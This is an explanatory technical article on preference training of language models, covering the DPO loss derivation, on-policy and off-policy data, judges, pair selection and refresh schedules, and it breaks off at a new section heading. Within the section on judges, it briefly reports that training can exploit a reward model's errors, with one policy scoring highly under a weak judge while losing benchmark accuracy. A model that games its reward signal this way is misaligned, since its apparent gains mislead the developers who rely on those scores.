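# Preference training on a model's own sampled outputs, and the constraints placed on their form

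## Trajectories, preference pairs and the offline method

Developers train a large language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and during supervised fine-tuning it learns to imitate good example answers. Preference training usually comes next. A person or a program compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the training algorithm then shifts the model's probabilities towards answers like it. One reason to train on comparisons is that people can often tell which of two answers is better in much less time than they would need to write a good one.

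A developer can collect answers and their labels once and train on that fixed set. Alternatively, the model can generate new answers during training, which a judge scores, and the scores are used to update the model. The fixed set is cheaper and simpler to work with, but researchers have long disputed whether it is as good. Following that dispute requires a few definitions and the derivation of the loss behind Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the standard method for fixed data.

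### A language model as a policy

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text until the program draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from scored actions. The prompt plus the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the full output is the trajectory. The policy, which assigns probabilities to actions in each state, is the language model itself. It can also be viewed as a distribution π(y | x) over complete responses y to a prompt x.

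The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(first token | x) + log π(second token | x, first token) + … + log π(last token | x, all earlier tokens)

A response of 60 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a natural log-probability of about −42, or roughly 9 chances in 10¹⁹. A log-probability alone is a poor guide to quality, and longer responses nearly always have lower ones. The useful quantity is the difference between the log-probabilities that two models assign to the same text. A difference of 2 means that one model is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as the other to produce exactly that response.

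### Rewards, preferences and the objective

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one of them labelled chosen and the other rejected. To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about where the labels come from, and nearly everyone in this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each response a hidden numerical reward r(x, y) and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the two rewards:

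P(y₁ beats y₂) = e^r(x, y₁) / ( e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂) ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model cannot represent a group of judges who mostly favour A over B, B over C and C over A, because no three rewards can reproduce that pattern.

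If the rewards were known, training could simply push them up. In practice a developer has an imperfect estimate of them, usually from a reward model, a network that has learned from preference pairs to give any response a score. Hence the usual objective contains a brake:

maximise  (average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π)  −  β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the policy concentrates on text that the reference model would rarely produce. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty: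 the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Both terms are averages over what the current policy would generate, so the older method optimises them by sampling from the policy, scoring the samples with the reward model and updating the policy by reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). This requires generating text inside the training loop and running several networks side by side, whereas DPO does not sample from the policy during training.

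### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation first finds the policy that would maximise the objective, and then rewrites the preference model in terms of that policy. Because the two terms average over the same samples, they fit under one average. Dividing by β and reversing the sign gives an equivalent problem:

minimise the average of  log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − r(x, y)/β

The reward term r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), so it can move into the denominator of the fraction:

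minimise the average of  log[ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The denominator is now the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that rises with its reward. Were it a proper probability distribution, the whole expression would be a KL divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. Its values do not add up to 1, however. Dividing by their sum over every possible response, written Z(x), repairs that. Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model but not on π, so bringing it in changes the objective only by a constant, and the best policy is

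π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

A toy case shows the effect of β in this formula. Suppose there are only two responses, and the reference model gives probability 0.8 to the one with reward 0 and 0.2 to the one with reward 1. The better response's probability rises to about 0.40 with β = 1, and to 0.9998 with β = 0.1. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the reward.

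The formula is older than DPO, and it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could produce. One can estimate it. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, draw 24 responses per prompt from the reference model for that purpose in their main runs, and then fit the policy to single scored responses. DPO takes another way round. Solving the formula for the reward gives

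r(x, y) = β · log[ π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β · log Z(x), so the term cancels:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( β · log[π_opt(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π_opt(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

What remains is to put the trainable policy π in the place of the unknown π_opt and to adjust it until the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising, on average over the pairs,

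DPO loss = −log σ( β · log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

The DPO loss is computed from log-probabilities of existing responses, so training requires no generation and no separate reward model. The expression β · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] serves as the reward, so the literature calls it the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that using this form loses no generality in principle. Two rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Each family of rewards related in this way contains one member of this form, provided the reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

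Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that preference training methods all have the same optimal policy in principle, but that reaching it would take full data coverage and unlimited computation. The original objective averages over responses the policy generates, while the DPO loss averages over the pairs in a dataset. With a finite dataset, the two can lead to different policies, because the probability of a response that appears in no pair changes only as a side effect of changes to those that do.

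### What one update does

Take a single pair with β = 0.1, the default value of Rafailov and colleagues.

| Response | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Difference | Implicit reward (× 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −44 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −50 | −47 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. The policy therefore implies a probability of σ(0.5), about 0.622, that the chosen response wins, and the loss is −log 0.622, about 0.474. This is lower than the loss of about 0.693 that every pair has at the start of training, when the policy and reference are the same model and every margin is 0.

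The gradient, which gives the direction of the next change to the model's parameters, follows from the chain rule. For one pair it is

gradient of the loss = −β · σ( implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen ) · ( gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected) )

Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so the last bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ factor in the middle is a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how wrong the current ordering is. In the example it is σ(−0.5), about 0.378, and β scales it down to 0.0378. The same pair had a weight of 0.5 at the start, and a pair in the wrong order by the same margin would have 0.622. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly therefore contribute less to the update than pairs it orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version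 without this weight can cause the model's text to degenerate. The weight applies to the whole response, and the log-probability is a sum over tokens, so training also lowers the probability of a good sentence inside a rejected response.

The loss depends only on the margin. Suppose the chosen response had fallen from −44 to −46 and the rejected one from −47 to −54. The differences are now −2 and −7, so the margin is still 0.5 and the loss is still 0.474, even though the policy has become about seven times less likely to produce the answer the judges preferred. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on post-training, shows this in an actual DPO run on a small model from the Olmo family, where the margin widens while the log-probability of the chosen responses can drift down. The probability lost by both responses has to go to other text, and the preference pair does not determine which text.

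The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert writes in the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this halves peak memory. Rafailov and colleagues used a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of one millionth, and raised β to 0.5 for one summarisation task.

### Offline or online, off-policy or on-policy

Writers on this subject use two pairs of terms that sound alike, and many use them interchangeably. They answer different questions.

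Training is online if it adds new responses and judgments as it goes, and offline if collection ended before the first update. It is on-policy if the current version of the policy produced the responses it now learns from, and off-policy if something else did. The terms on-policy and off-policy come from reinforcement learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes the target policy, which is being trained, from the behaviour policy, which produces the data. Learning is off-policy when the two differ. For language models, the behaviour policy may be a stronger model, a human writer or last week's copy of the same model.

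| | Current policy produced the responses (on-policy) | Something else produced them (off-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Collection ended before training (offline) | Possible only at the first update, with data sampled from the starting model | A public dataset of other models' answers; also the starting model's own data after the first update |
| Collection continues (online) | Fresh samples from the current policy for every update | Fresh samples from an older copy of the policy, or a mix with other sources |

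The top left cell causes most of the confusion, because DPO has a reputation as an off-policy method. The procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline begins by sampling both responses from the reference model, which is also where the policy starts. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as learning from fixed samples of the reference model. Such a dataset is offline by any definition, but it is also on-policy for the first update. It is on-policy only for that update, because the policy then differs from the model that generated the data.

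Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two gaps in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. The initial distribution shift is the difference between the source of the dataset's responses and the starting policy. The gradual distribution shift is the difference that develops as the policy moves away from its starting point. Sampling the dataset from the starting model removes the initial shift but leaves the gradual one. In the worked example, if the reference model produced both responses, the policy is now about 20 (e³) times less likely to produce the rejected one than it was when the dataset was sampled. Further updates would keep correcting an error that the model has largely stopped making, while any errors it has acquired since are missing from the dataset.

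The initial shift can also be large. Guo and colleagues compared human-ranked texts sampled from GPT-2 Large, a small early model, with responses from the newer PaLM 2. The PaLM 2 responses had clearly lower log-probabilities under GPT-2 Large. Length can explain part of such a gap, since summing over more tokens gives a lower log-probability. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found a similar pattern using 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset. It compared the dataset's responses with responses sampled from each of several starting models. Models gave their own responses the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. When the reference model that produced a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses to move the starting policy towards the data.

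The DPO loss can be computed on any two texts with a preference label, whoever produced them, and Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count that as an advantage. It also lets them run an experiment in which only the age of the sampler changes. One copy of the model generates responses while another trains, and the generating copy is refreshed every s updates. With s = 1, training is online and on-policy. Values of 5, 10 or 100 give what they call semi-online training. With s = ∞, the generating copy keeps its starting parameters throughout, which is ordinary offline DPO on the model's own data. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, likewise keep the loss fixed and vary only where the responses come from, and they find that the online version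 performs better.

Researchers apply these labels less strictly in their papers. Guo and colleagues call training "online" only if the current policy generates the responses and the feedback arrives immediately. Lambert reports that the makers of the open model Tülu 3 described preference data as "on-policy" when some of the responses in a fixed dataset came from the model they were tuning. Tajwar and colleagues class methods that sample constantly from the policy as a form of "offline" learning, because the reward model scoring the samples learned from a fixed dataset. Even under strict definitions, some cases are borderline. PPO often makes several updates on one batch of samples, so the batch is slightly out of date by the second update. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) still classes PPO as on-policy because the mismatch is small and the algorithm corrects for it, whereas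 Lanchantin and colleagues refer to "a small amount of off-policy learning". When a paper reports that on-policy data helped, the first thing to check is which model produced the responses, and how many updates earlier.

### What "trajectory-based" means

"Trajectory" is used even more loosely. Zhao and colleagues apply it to any complete token sequence a model learns from, including demonstrations and other models' outputs. Cheng and colleagues use it for worked solutions from a stronger model. Their survey of earlier work also includes "single-trajectory" methods, which learn from one scored response where DPO needs two, and "trajectory balance", a family of losses. Elsewhere, a "reasoning trajectory" is only the chain of intermediate steps before an answer.

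From here on, "trajectory" has the narrower meaning of one complete sampled output, from the end of the prompt to the end of the response, including any reasoning and tool calls. Training is trajectory-based when the policy samples such outputs during training, a judge scores each one as a whole, and the scores are used to update the policy. The judge may be a person, a reward model or a program that checks the answer. The scores may be used to form preference pairs for the DPO loss, or used directly in a method that compares each sample with others for the same prompt. Offline DPO also works on whole responses, with one weight for all the tokens of a pair. It differs from trajectory-based training in whether the model being trained produced the responses, and how recently.

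## Sampling the model's own responses and turning them into pairs

Training a model on its own outputs works in a loop. The developer picks a batch of prompts and has the model write K responses to each. A judge scores the responses, and the developer takes two per prompt as the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair. The developer then drops the prompts that gave no usable pair and updates the model on the remaining pairs, for example with the DPO loss. From time to time, the developer also updates the sampler, the copy of the model that writes the responses, to the latest weights.

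Parts of this loop are older than DPO. In rejection sampling, the developer samples several responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the model to imitate it, as Meta did for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. Three proposals from early 2024 used the model's own outputs to make pairs. Zixiang Chen and colleagues proposed self-play fine-tuning, in which the chosen response is an existing good answer and the rejected one comes from an earlier version of the model, so no judge is needed. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding models, in which the model grades its own responses and trains on the resulting pairs in rounds. Guo and colleagues sampled two new responses for every update and had another language model pick the better one.

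### Prompts and samples

Prompts are easy to collect because they need no written answers, but the judge must be able to score the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues took their maths prompts from NuminaMath, a public collection of problems with reference answers, and filtered it heavily. They removed proof questions, because a program cannot check a proof by comparing final answers, multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess without useful reasoning, and synthetic problems, whose reference answers may be wrong. That left 261,440 problems. For open-ended requests, they used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. According to its *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), the company 01.AI scored prompts for complexity and used the high-scoring ones as seeds for new, harder prompts.

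The developer then sets K and the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour tokens that are already likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.8 changes these to about 0.85 and 0.15. A related setting, top-p, excludes unlikely tokens. At 0.95, the sampler draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

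Lanchantin and colleagues set both values to 1, so their responses were exact samples from the sampler's distribution. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a temperature of 0.8. The lower temperature gives fewer odd word choices but less variety, which can make it harder to find two responses that differ in quality, as a pair requires. 01.AI varied the temperature from sample to sample when it built its first set of pairs.

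### Judges

A reward model is fast and works on any kind of prompt, but it has consistent errors that training can exploit. Lanchantin and colleagues used one that tended to favour long answers, so they corrected for length when choosing which version of the trained model to keep.

A verifier avoids learned preferences of this kind, but it exists only for tasks with checkable answers and takes some care to build. A verifier for maths must treat 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer, so Lanchantin and colleagues used an open-source checking tool instead of exact text matching. A verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to tell from two screenshots whether an action in an app succeeded, and likewise cautions that a correct verdict in its pairs does not guarantee a correct explanation.

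Another language model can act as judge, following written instructions. The developer can change the criteria by editing the instructions, without retraining the judge, and can use different criteria for different prompts. Each response or comparison requires a call to a large model, and there may be legal limits on which models can be used. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), who describe a family of open Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4*, ruled out using OpenAI's proprietary models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama to produce training data because their terms conflicted, or might conflict, with the project's release policy.

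Finally, the model can judge its own responses, which removes the need for a second model. But it misses the same flaws when judging as when writing, and its standards can drift as training changes it.

The strength of the judge matters a good deal. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran online DPO on small models with several judges. The weakest judge was a reward model built on the older DeBERTa network. Some policies trained with it won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting model when that same judge scored them, but their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

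### Picking two responses out of K

When a verifier scores the responses, Lanchantin and colleagues pick one correct response at random as chosen and one incorrect response at random as rejected. All correct responses have the same score, so they can't be ranked. They also tried averaging the loss over every possible pairing of a correct with an incorrect response, which made no substantial difference.

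When a reward model scores the responses, the usual method is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. This pair has the widest gap in scores, so its order is less likely to be wrong. For the same reason, 01.AI also dropped pairs whose scores were too close.

Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the best sampled response with the worst did not steadily improve results as the number of samples grew, even though more samples give a better best response and a wider gap between the two. They took four models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200, and measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a language model compares the trained model's answers with a baseline's. Performance fluctuated for one model and declined for the others, in one case after a slight rise.

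To find out why, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's 200 scores and picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those nearest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ. They trained each of the four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results came from pairing a chosen response at the top or near μ + 2σ with a rejected response near μ − 2σ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.18%, about 3 percentage points higher than the conventional method. Pairing two good responses worked poorly, with a win rate of 34.63% for μ + 2σ against μ + σ.

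The worst response is therefore a bad choice for the rejected response when K is large. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss of the six combinations for which Xiao and colleagues recorded it, which they took as a possible sign of overfitting. A plausible explanation is that the worst of 200 responses is often broken text, which the model can learn to tell apart from good text without learning much about quality.

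Their remedy is to take the best of all K responses as chosen and the worst of 5 random ones as rejected. With this rule, performance rose with K up to a point. They describe the worst of 5 as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but the match is rough, since in a normal distribution the worst of 5 lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 about 2.7 below.

### How often a verifier gives a usable pair

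A verifier gives a pair only if at least one response is correct and at least one is incorrect. Let p be the model's success rate on a prompt. If the K responses are independent, all of them are correct with probability p^K and all are incorrect with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of a usable pair is what remains:

P(usable pair) = 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

| Success rate p | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
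|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 18% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 42% | 75% | 94% | more than 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 99% | more than 99% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt that the model nearly always solves yields as few pairs as one it nearly always fails. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, prove the same result for group-relative methods, where a group of samples with identical scores produces no update. *ThinkPrior* (2026), which estimates prompt difficulty before sampling, adds that the chance of drawing both a success and a failure is zero only at p = 0 and p = 1. Any prompt that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails will therefore eventually give a pair, though it may take many samples.

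Very hard prompts can stop training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter model solved only 0.08% of school-level maths problems when the prompt contained no worked examples. With 8 samples per problem, 99.4% of groups would contain only wrong answers. A run of 200 updates would use 6,400 groups to obtain about 40 informative ones. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups were then informative. The problems and the model's parameters were the same in both cases, so difficulty depended on the prompt wording as well as the model and the problem.

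A larger K yields usable pairs from more of the hard prompts, but it does not reduce the number of samples needed per pair. At p = 0.1, a developer who takes one pair per prompt needs about 11 samples per usable pair with K = 2 and about 14 with K = 8. When prompts are plentiful, spreading the same number of samples over more prompts yields at least as many pairs. A large K makes more sense when hard prompts are scarce, or when a reward model ranks the responses and drawing more samples improves the best one.

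Developers can also choose prompts by difficulty. Luo and colleagues set a maximum share of wasted groups and solve for the range of success rates that stays below it. For K = 8 and a limit of 10%, the range is about 25% to 75%. They reduce the weight of successful samples on prompts outside this range. They also keep a running average of each prompt's success rate, because an estimate from 8 or 16 samples varies between passes even if the model has not changed.

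It is safer to skip a hard prompt for one round and try it again later than to discard it for good. At a success rate of 10%, 8 samples all fail 43% of the time, so one failed group is weak evidence that a prompt is too hard. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined a published rule that labels a prompt as too hard only if several runs agree. A pooled evaluation with 128 samples per prompt had put 292 prompts below the threshold for success, and the rule, applied to five runs, labeled 74 of them as too hard. Of the remaining 218, 116 were solved at least once in a later evaluation with 128 samples. Success rates also change during training. Easy prompts approach 100% and stop giving pairs, while some prompts that used to fail every time begin to give them.

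Lanchantin and colleagues skip a prompt for the current update if its responses are all correct or all incorrect, which happened with roughly half their maths prompts. When they trained on maths and chat together, they supplied twice as many maths prompts to compensate. *Q-Reflector* lost a roughly similar share of its inputs. It sampled five responses per input at a temperature of 0.8 and got 559 pairs from 880 inputs. Each input could give up to two pairs, so between 280 and 559 inputs were usable. Some inputs were lost because responses broke the output format or exceeded the length limit.

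*CoME* (2026), on agents that operate mobile phones, builds pairs even from prompts whose samples are all correct or all wrong. If all are correct, it ranks them by secondary scores for their reasoning. If all are wrong, it rejects the sample that does worst on a secondary score, but the chosen response is the reference solution, which the model did not write.

Reward models rarely give two responses the same score, so nearly every prompt yields a pair, and developers have to choose which pairs to use. Oh and colleagues compared random selection with a more elaborate method, which picks the prompts where the model's responses are most varied and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, the elaborate method gave no consistent gain in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did improve stability in one case, that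 of Gemma-2B, a small and fragile model. With one judge, Gemma-2B lost almost 10 points of benchmark accuracy on average under random selection, with wide variation between runs, but lost none under the elaborate method.

### Refreshing the sampler

The remaining setting is s, the number of updates between refreshes, which puts the common training schemes on a single scale.

| Scheme | Interval s | What speaks for it |
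|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Infinite: the starting model writes every response | The developer can sample, judge and inspect all the data before training begins |
| Iterative | One full pass over a dataset, often hundreds of updates or more | Simple to run as separate stages, with time for human labelling between them |
| Semi-online | A few updates to about a hundred | Samples stay fairly recent, and generation can run in parallel with training |
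| Fully online | 1 | Every update uses samples from the current model |

The boundaries are loose, and the same refresh interval can cover a different number of passes over the prompts. In the chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, one pass over the 1,000 prompts took 32 updates, so an interval of 100 updates would have meant about three passes between refreshes.

The main argument for a longer interval is that it uses hardware more efficiently. With s = 1, the sampler has to wait for each update and the trainer has to wait for new samples. With s = 100, the sampler can generate responses for all 100 updates at once, on as many machines as are available. This matters most when responses are long or the model is large. In the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, moderate values of s did about as well as s = 1.

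The developer decides separately whether to keep the reference model fixed or replace it whenever the sampler changes. Lanchantin and colleagues replaced it in their online and semi-online DPO runs on maths and kept it fixed in those on chat. With a fixed reference, the penalty applies to the policy's total distance from the starting model. Replacing the reference means the policy can move further over many rounds, because the penalty then applies only to the distance since the last replacement.

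### The LLM-jp-4 recipe

The LLM-jp-4 report (Liu et al., October 2026) gives an unusually complete account of a current pipeline. It covers two models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters; the second uses about 4 billion per token. Both generate reasoning before the final answer, at low, medium or high effort. After supervised fine-tuning, they were trained with DPO on their own samples, without reinforcement learning.

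Most of the prompts were randomly selected from those used in fine-tuning, and the rest were an extra set on safety. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote four responses at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. Each of the two models was trained only on its own responses.

The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It scored most responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and responses to safety prompts from 1 to 5 for safety. It was instructed to judge mainly the final answer and not to penalize differences in reasoning length caused by the effort setting.

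The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. With whole-number scores and only four samples, ties are common. In a tie, the team drew one chosen response at random from the top group and up to two rejected responses from the bottom group. A pair then had to pass several filters:

- For helpfulness, the best score had to be above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst.
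- For safety, the best score had to be above 3 and at least 1 point higher than the worst.
- The longer of the two could have at most 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter, to stop the model from learning that longer answers are better.
- Neither sequence could exceed 64,000 tokens or so, the longest input that the models accept.

This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. Training ran for two passes with 256 pairs per update and a peak learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁷. The reference model was the fine-tuned model, and β was 0.5, five times the default used by Rafailov and colleagues.

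High-effort reasoning gave far fewer pairs on some sources. One set of maths prompts gave the smaller model 5,000 pairs at low effort, 5,000 at medium and only 874 at high. Under the usable-pair formula, this may be because more reasoning makes most answers correct, so the four scores are alike. The length limit may also have removed some high-effort responses, which are longer.

On the scale of s, this is one-shot training, and by the end of the second pass the sampler was about 1,200 updates old.

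Two years earlier, 01.AI used more compute for sampling. It first trained Yi-Lightning with offline DPO on pairs from the model's fine-tuned version. In two further rounds, the most recent model generated 16 responses per prompt and a reward model picked the pair. The two projects used different models, judges and data, so comparing their results would not show whether the 16 samples and two further rounds were worth the extra compute.

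### Which half of the pair matters

Every pairing rule rests on some idea of what the model learns from a pair. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that it learns mostly from the chosen response. Part of their argument is mathematical. Suppose that for each prompt the chosen responses follow a distribution π_chosen, the rejected ones follow π_rejected, and the two are independent. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then proportional to

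π_ref(y | x) · ( π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x) )^(1/β)

DPO therefore moves probability towards responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. With β = 0.1, a response that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected has its probability multiplied by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the result is exactly π_chosen, so the policy learns to reproduce the chosen responses but not to improve on them. Changes to the rejected distribution matter little if they affect only responses that are rare among the chosen.

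Their main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 project and 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. They collected five responses to each prompt from several sources and used a reward model to rank them from best to worst. They then varied one response in each pair while holding the other fixed. The table gives the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model started at 12.7%.

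| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. The second gain is small but steady on this benchmark, and it favours using the worst response as the rejected one. On a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant 2, the order was irregular.

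A further test separated the effect of the chosen responses' quality from that of the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Widening the gap by swapping the rejected responses, while keeping the chosen ones identical, added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Using better chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Pan and colleagues infer that large gaps seem to help mainly because pairs with large gaps tend to contain better chosen responses.

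They also study the case in which the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones, much as in self-play fine-tuning. For small β, they show that the gradient is approximately that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The two methods gave similar results. DPO scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback and 19.0% on Open Assistant 2, while further fine-tuning scored 35.8% and 18.7%. By this reasoning, the reference solutions that *CoME* substitutes when every sample fails work largely as examples to imitate.

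Whether the policy itself wrote the rejected response may matter more than how bad the response is. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of data with rejected responses from the policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. The same step added only 1.9 points when the chosen responses were low quality, and increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come to a different view in *Decomposing the Delta*, based on experiments on mathematical reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B, which was already good at maths, on responses from the smaller Nemotron-4B. From one set of 3,500 problems they built four datasets, one for each combination of correct and incorrect answers as the chosen and rejected responses. Training on any of the four raised accuracy from about 71.1%, even when the incorrect answer was chosen over the correct one. The conventional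 pairing, correct over incorrect, raised it most, to 73.0%, and incorrect over incorrect raised it least, to 71.9%.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal comes partly from the correctness of the answer, and that much of the rest comes from the quality of the reasoning. They base the second claim on another experiment, in which a language model rated the reasoning in 16,500 pairs from a strong and a weak generator. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on all of them. The most reliable criterion was whether each step followed from the one before.

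The gains from reversed labels are harder to explain this way, unless the incorrect solutions were better reasoned. These gains may come from something that any DPO training on such text would change, such as style or length. Results for the four datasets also differ by at most 1.1 points, which is weak evidence for any explanation.

The sharpest conflict with Pan and colleagues concerns weak chosen responses. Lee and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which s1-7B, a weaker model, wrote the chosen response and s1-3B, weaker still, the rejected one. Fine-tuning on the s1-7B responses alone made the model worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO on verified pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. This should not happen if the chosen response sets a ceiling on the model's performance, so the model must have learned something from the contrast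 between the two responses.

Outside maths, the correctness of the rejected response also mattered more than that of the chosen one, though the differences were tiny. On science and engineering questions, models trained on the two datasets with incorrect rejected responses scored 57.26% and 57.09%, while those trained on the two with correct rejected responses scored 56.72% and 56.63%.

The disagreement probably comes partly from how much each starting model could gain by imitation. Pan and colleagues began with a model that won 12.7% of comparisons on a chat benchmark and gave it responses from stronger systems. Lee and colleagues began with a strong reasoning model and gave it maths solutions that were often no better than its own. The finding that large-gap pairs are the most useful is compatible with both views, because Lee and colleagues selected pairs by the gap without holding the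 quality of the chosen response constant.

Neither study used pairs in which the model being trained wrote both responses. When it does, the best available chosen response is the best of K samples, so its quality depends on K and on the judge, and the rejected response is always something the model does write. The closest direct evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, who trained each model on its own responses. Their results support drawing extra samples to find a better chosen response. They also show that the choice of rejected response matters, because replacing the worst response with one that was bad but not the worst improved results by about 3 points.

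## Updating the model from its samples

Once the judge has scored the samples, the training program uses the scores to update the model's parameters. Each method in use gives every response a coefficient, multiplies it by the gradient of log π(response), and moves the parameters in the direction of the sum. A positive coefficient makes a response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The methods differ in how they compute the coefficients and in how well those coefficients work once the model has changed since producing the samples.

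The same example applies to all of them. The policy writes four responses to a prompt, A, B, C and D, and a reward model scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Training has just begun, so the policy and the reference model are still identical. The coefficient β is 0.1.

### Online DPO and online IPO

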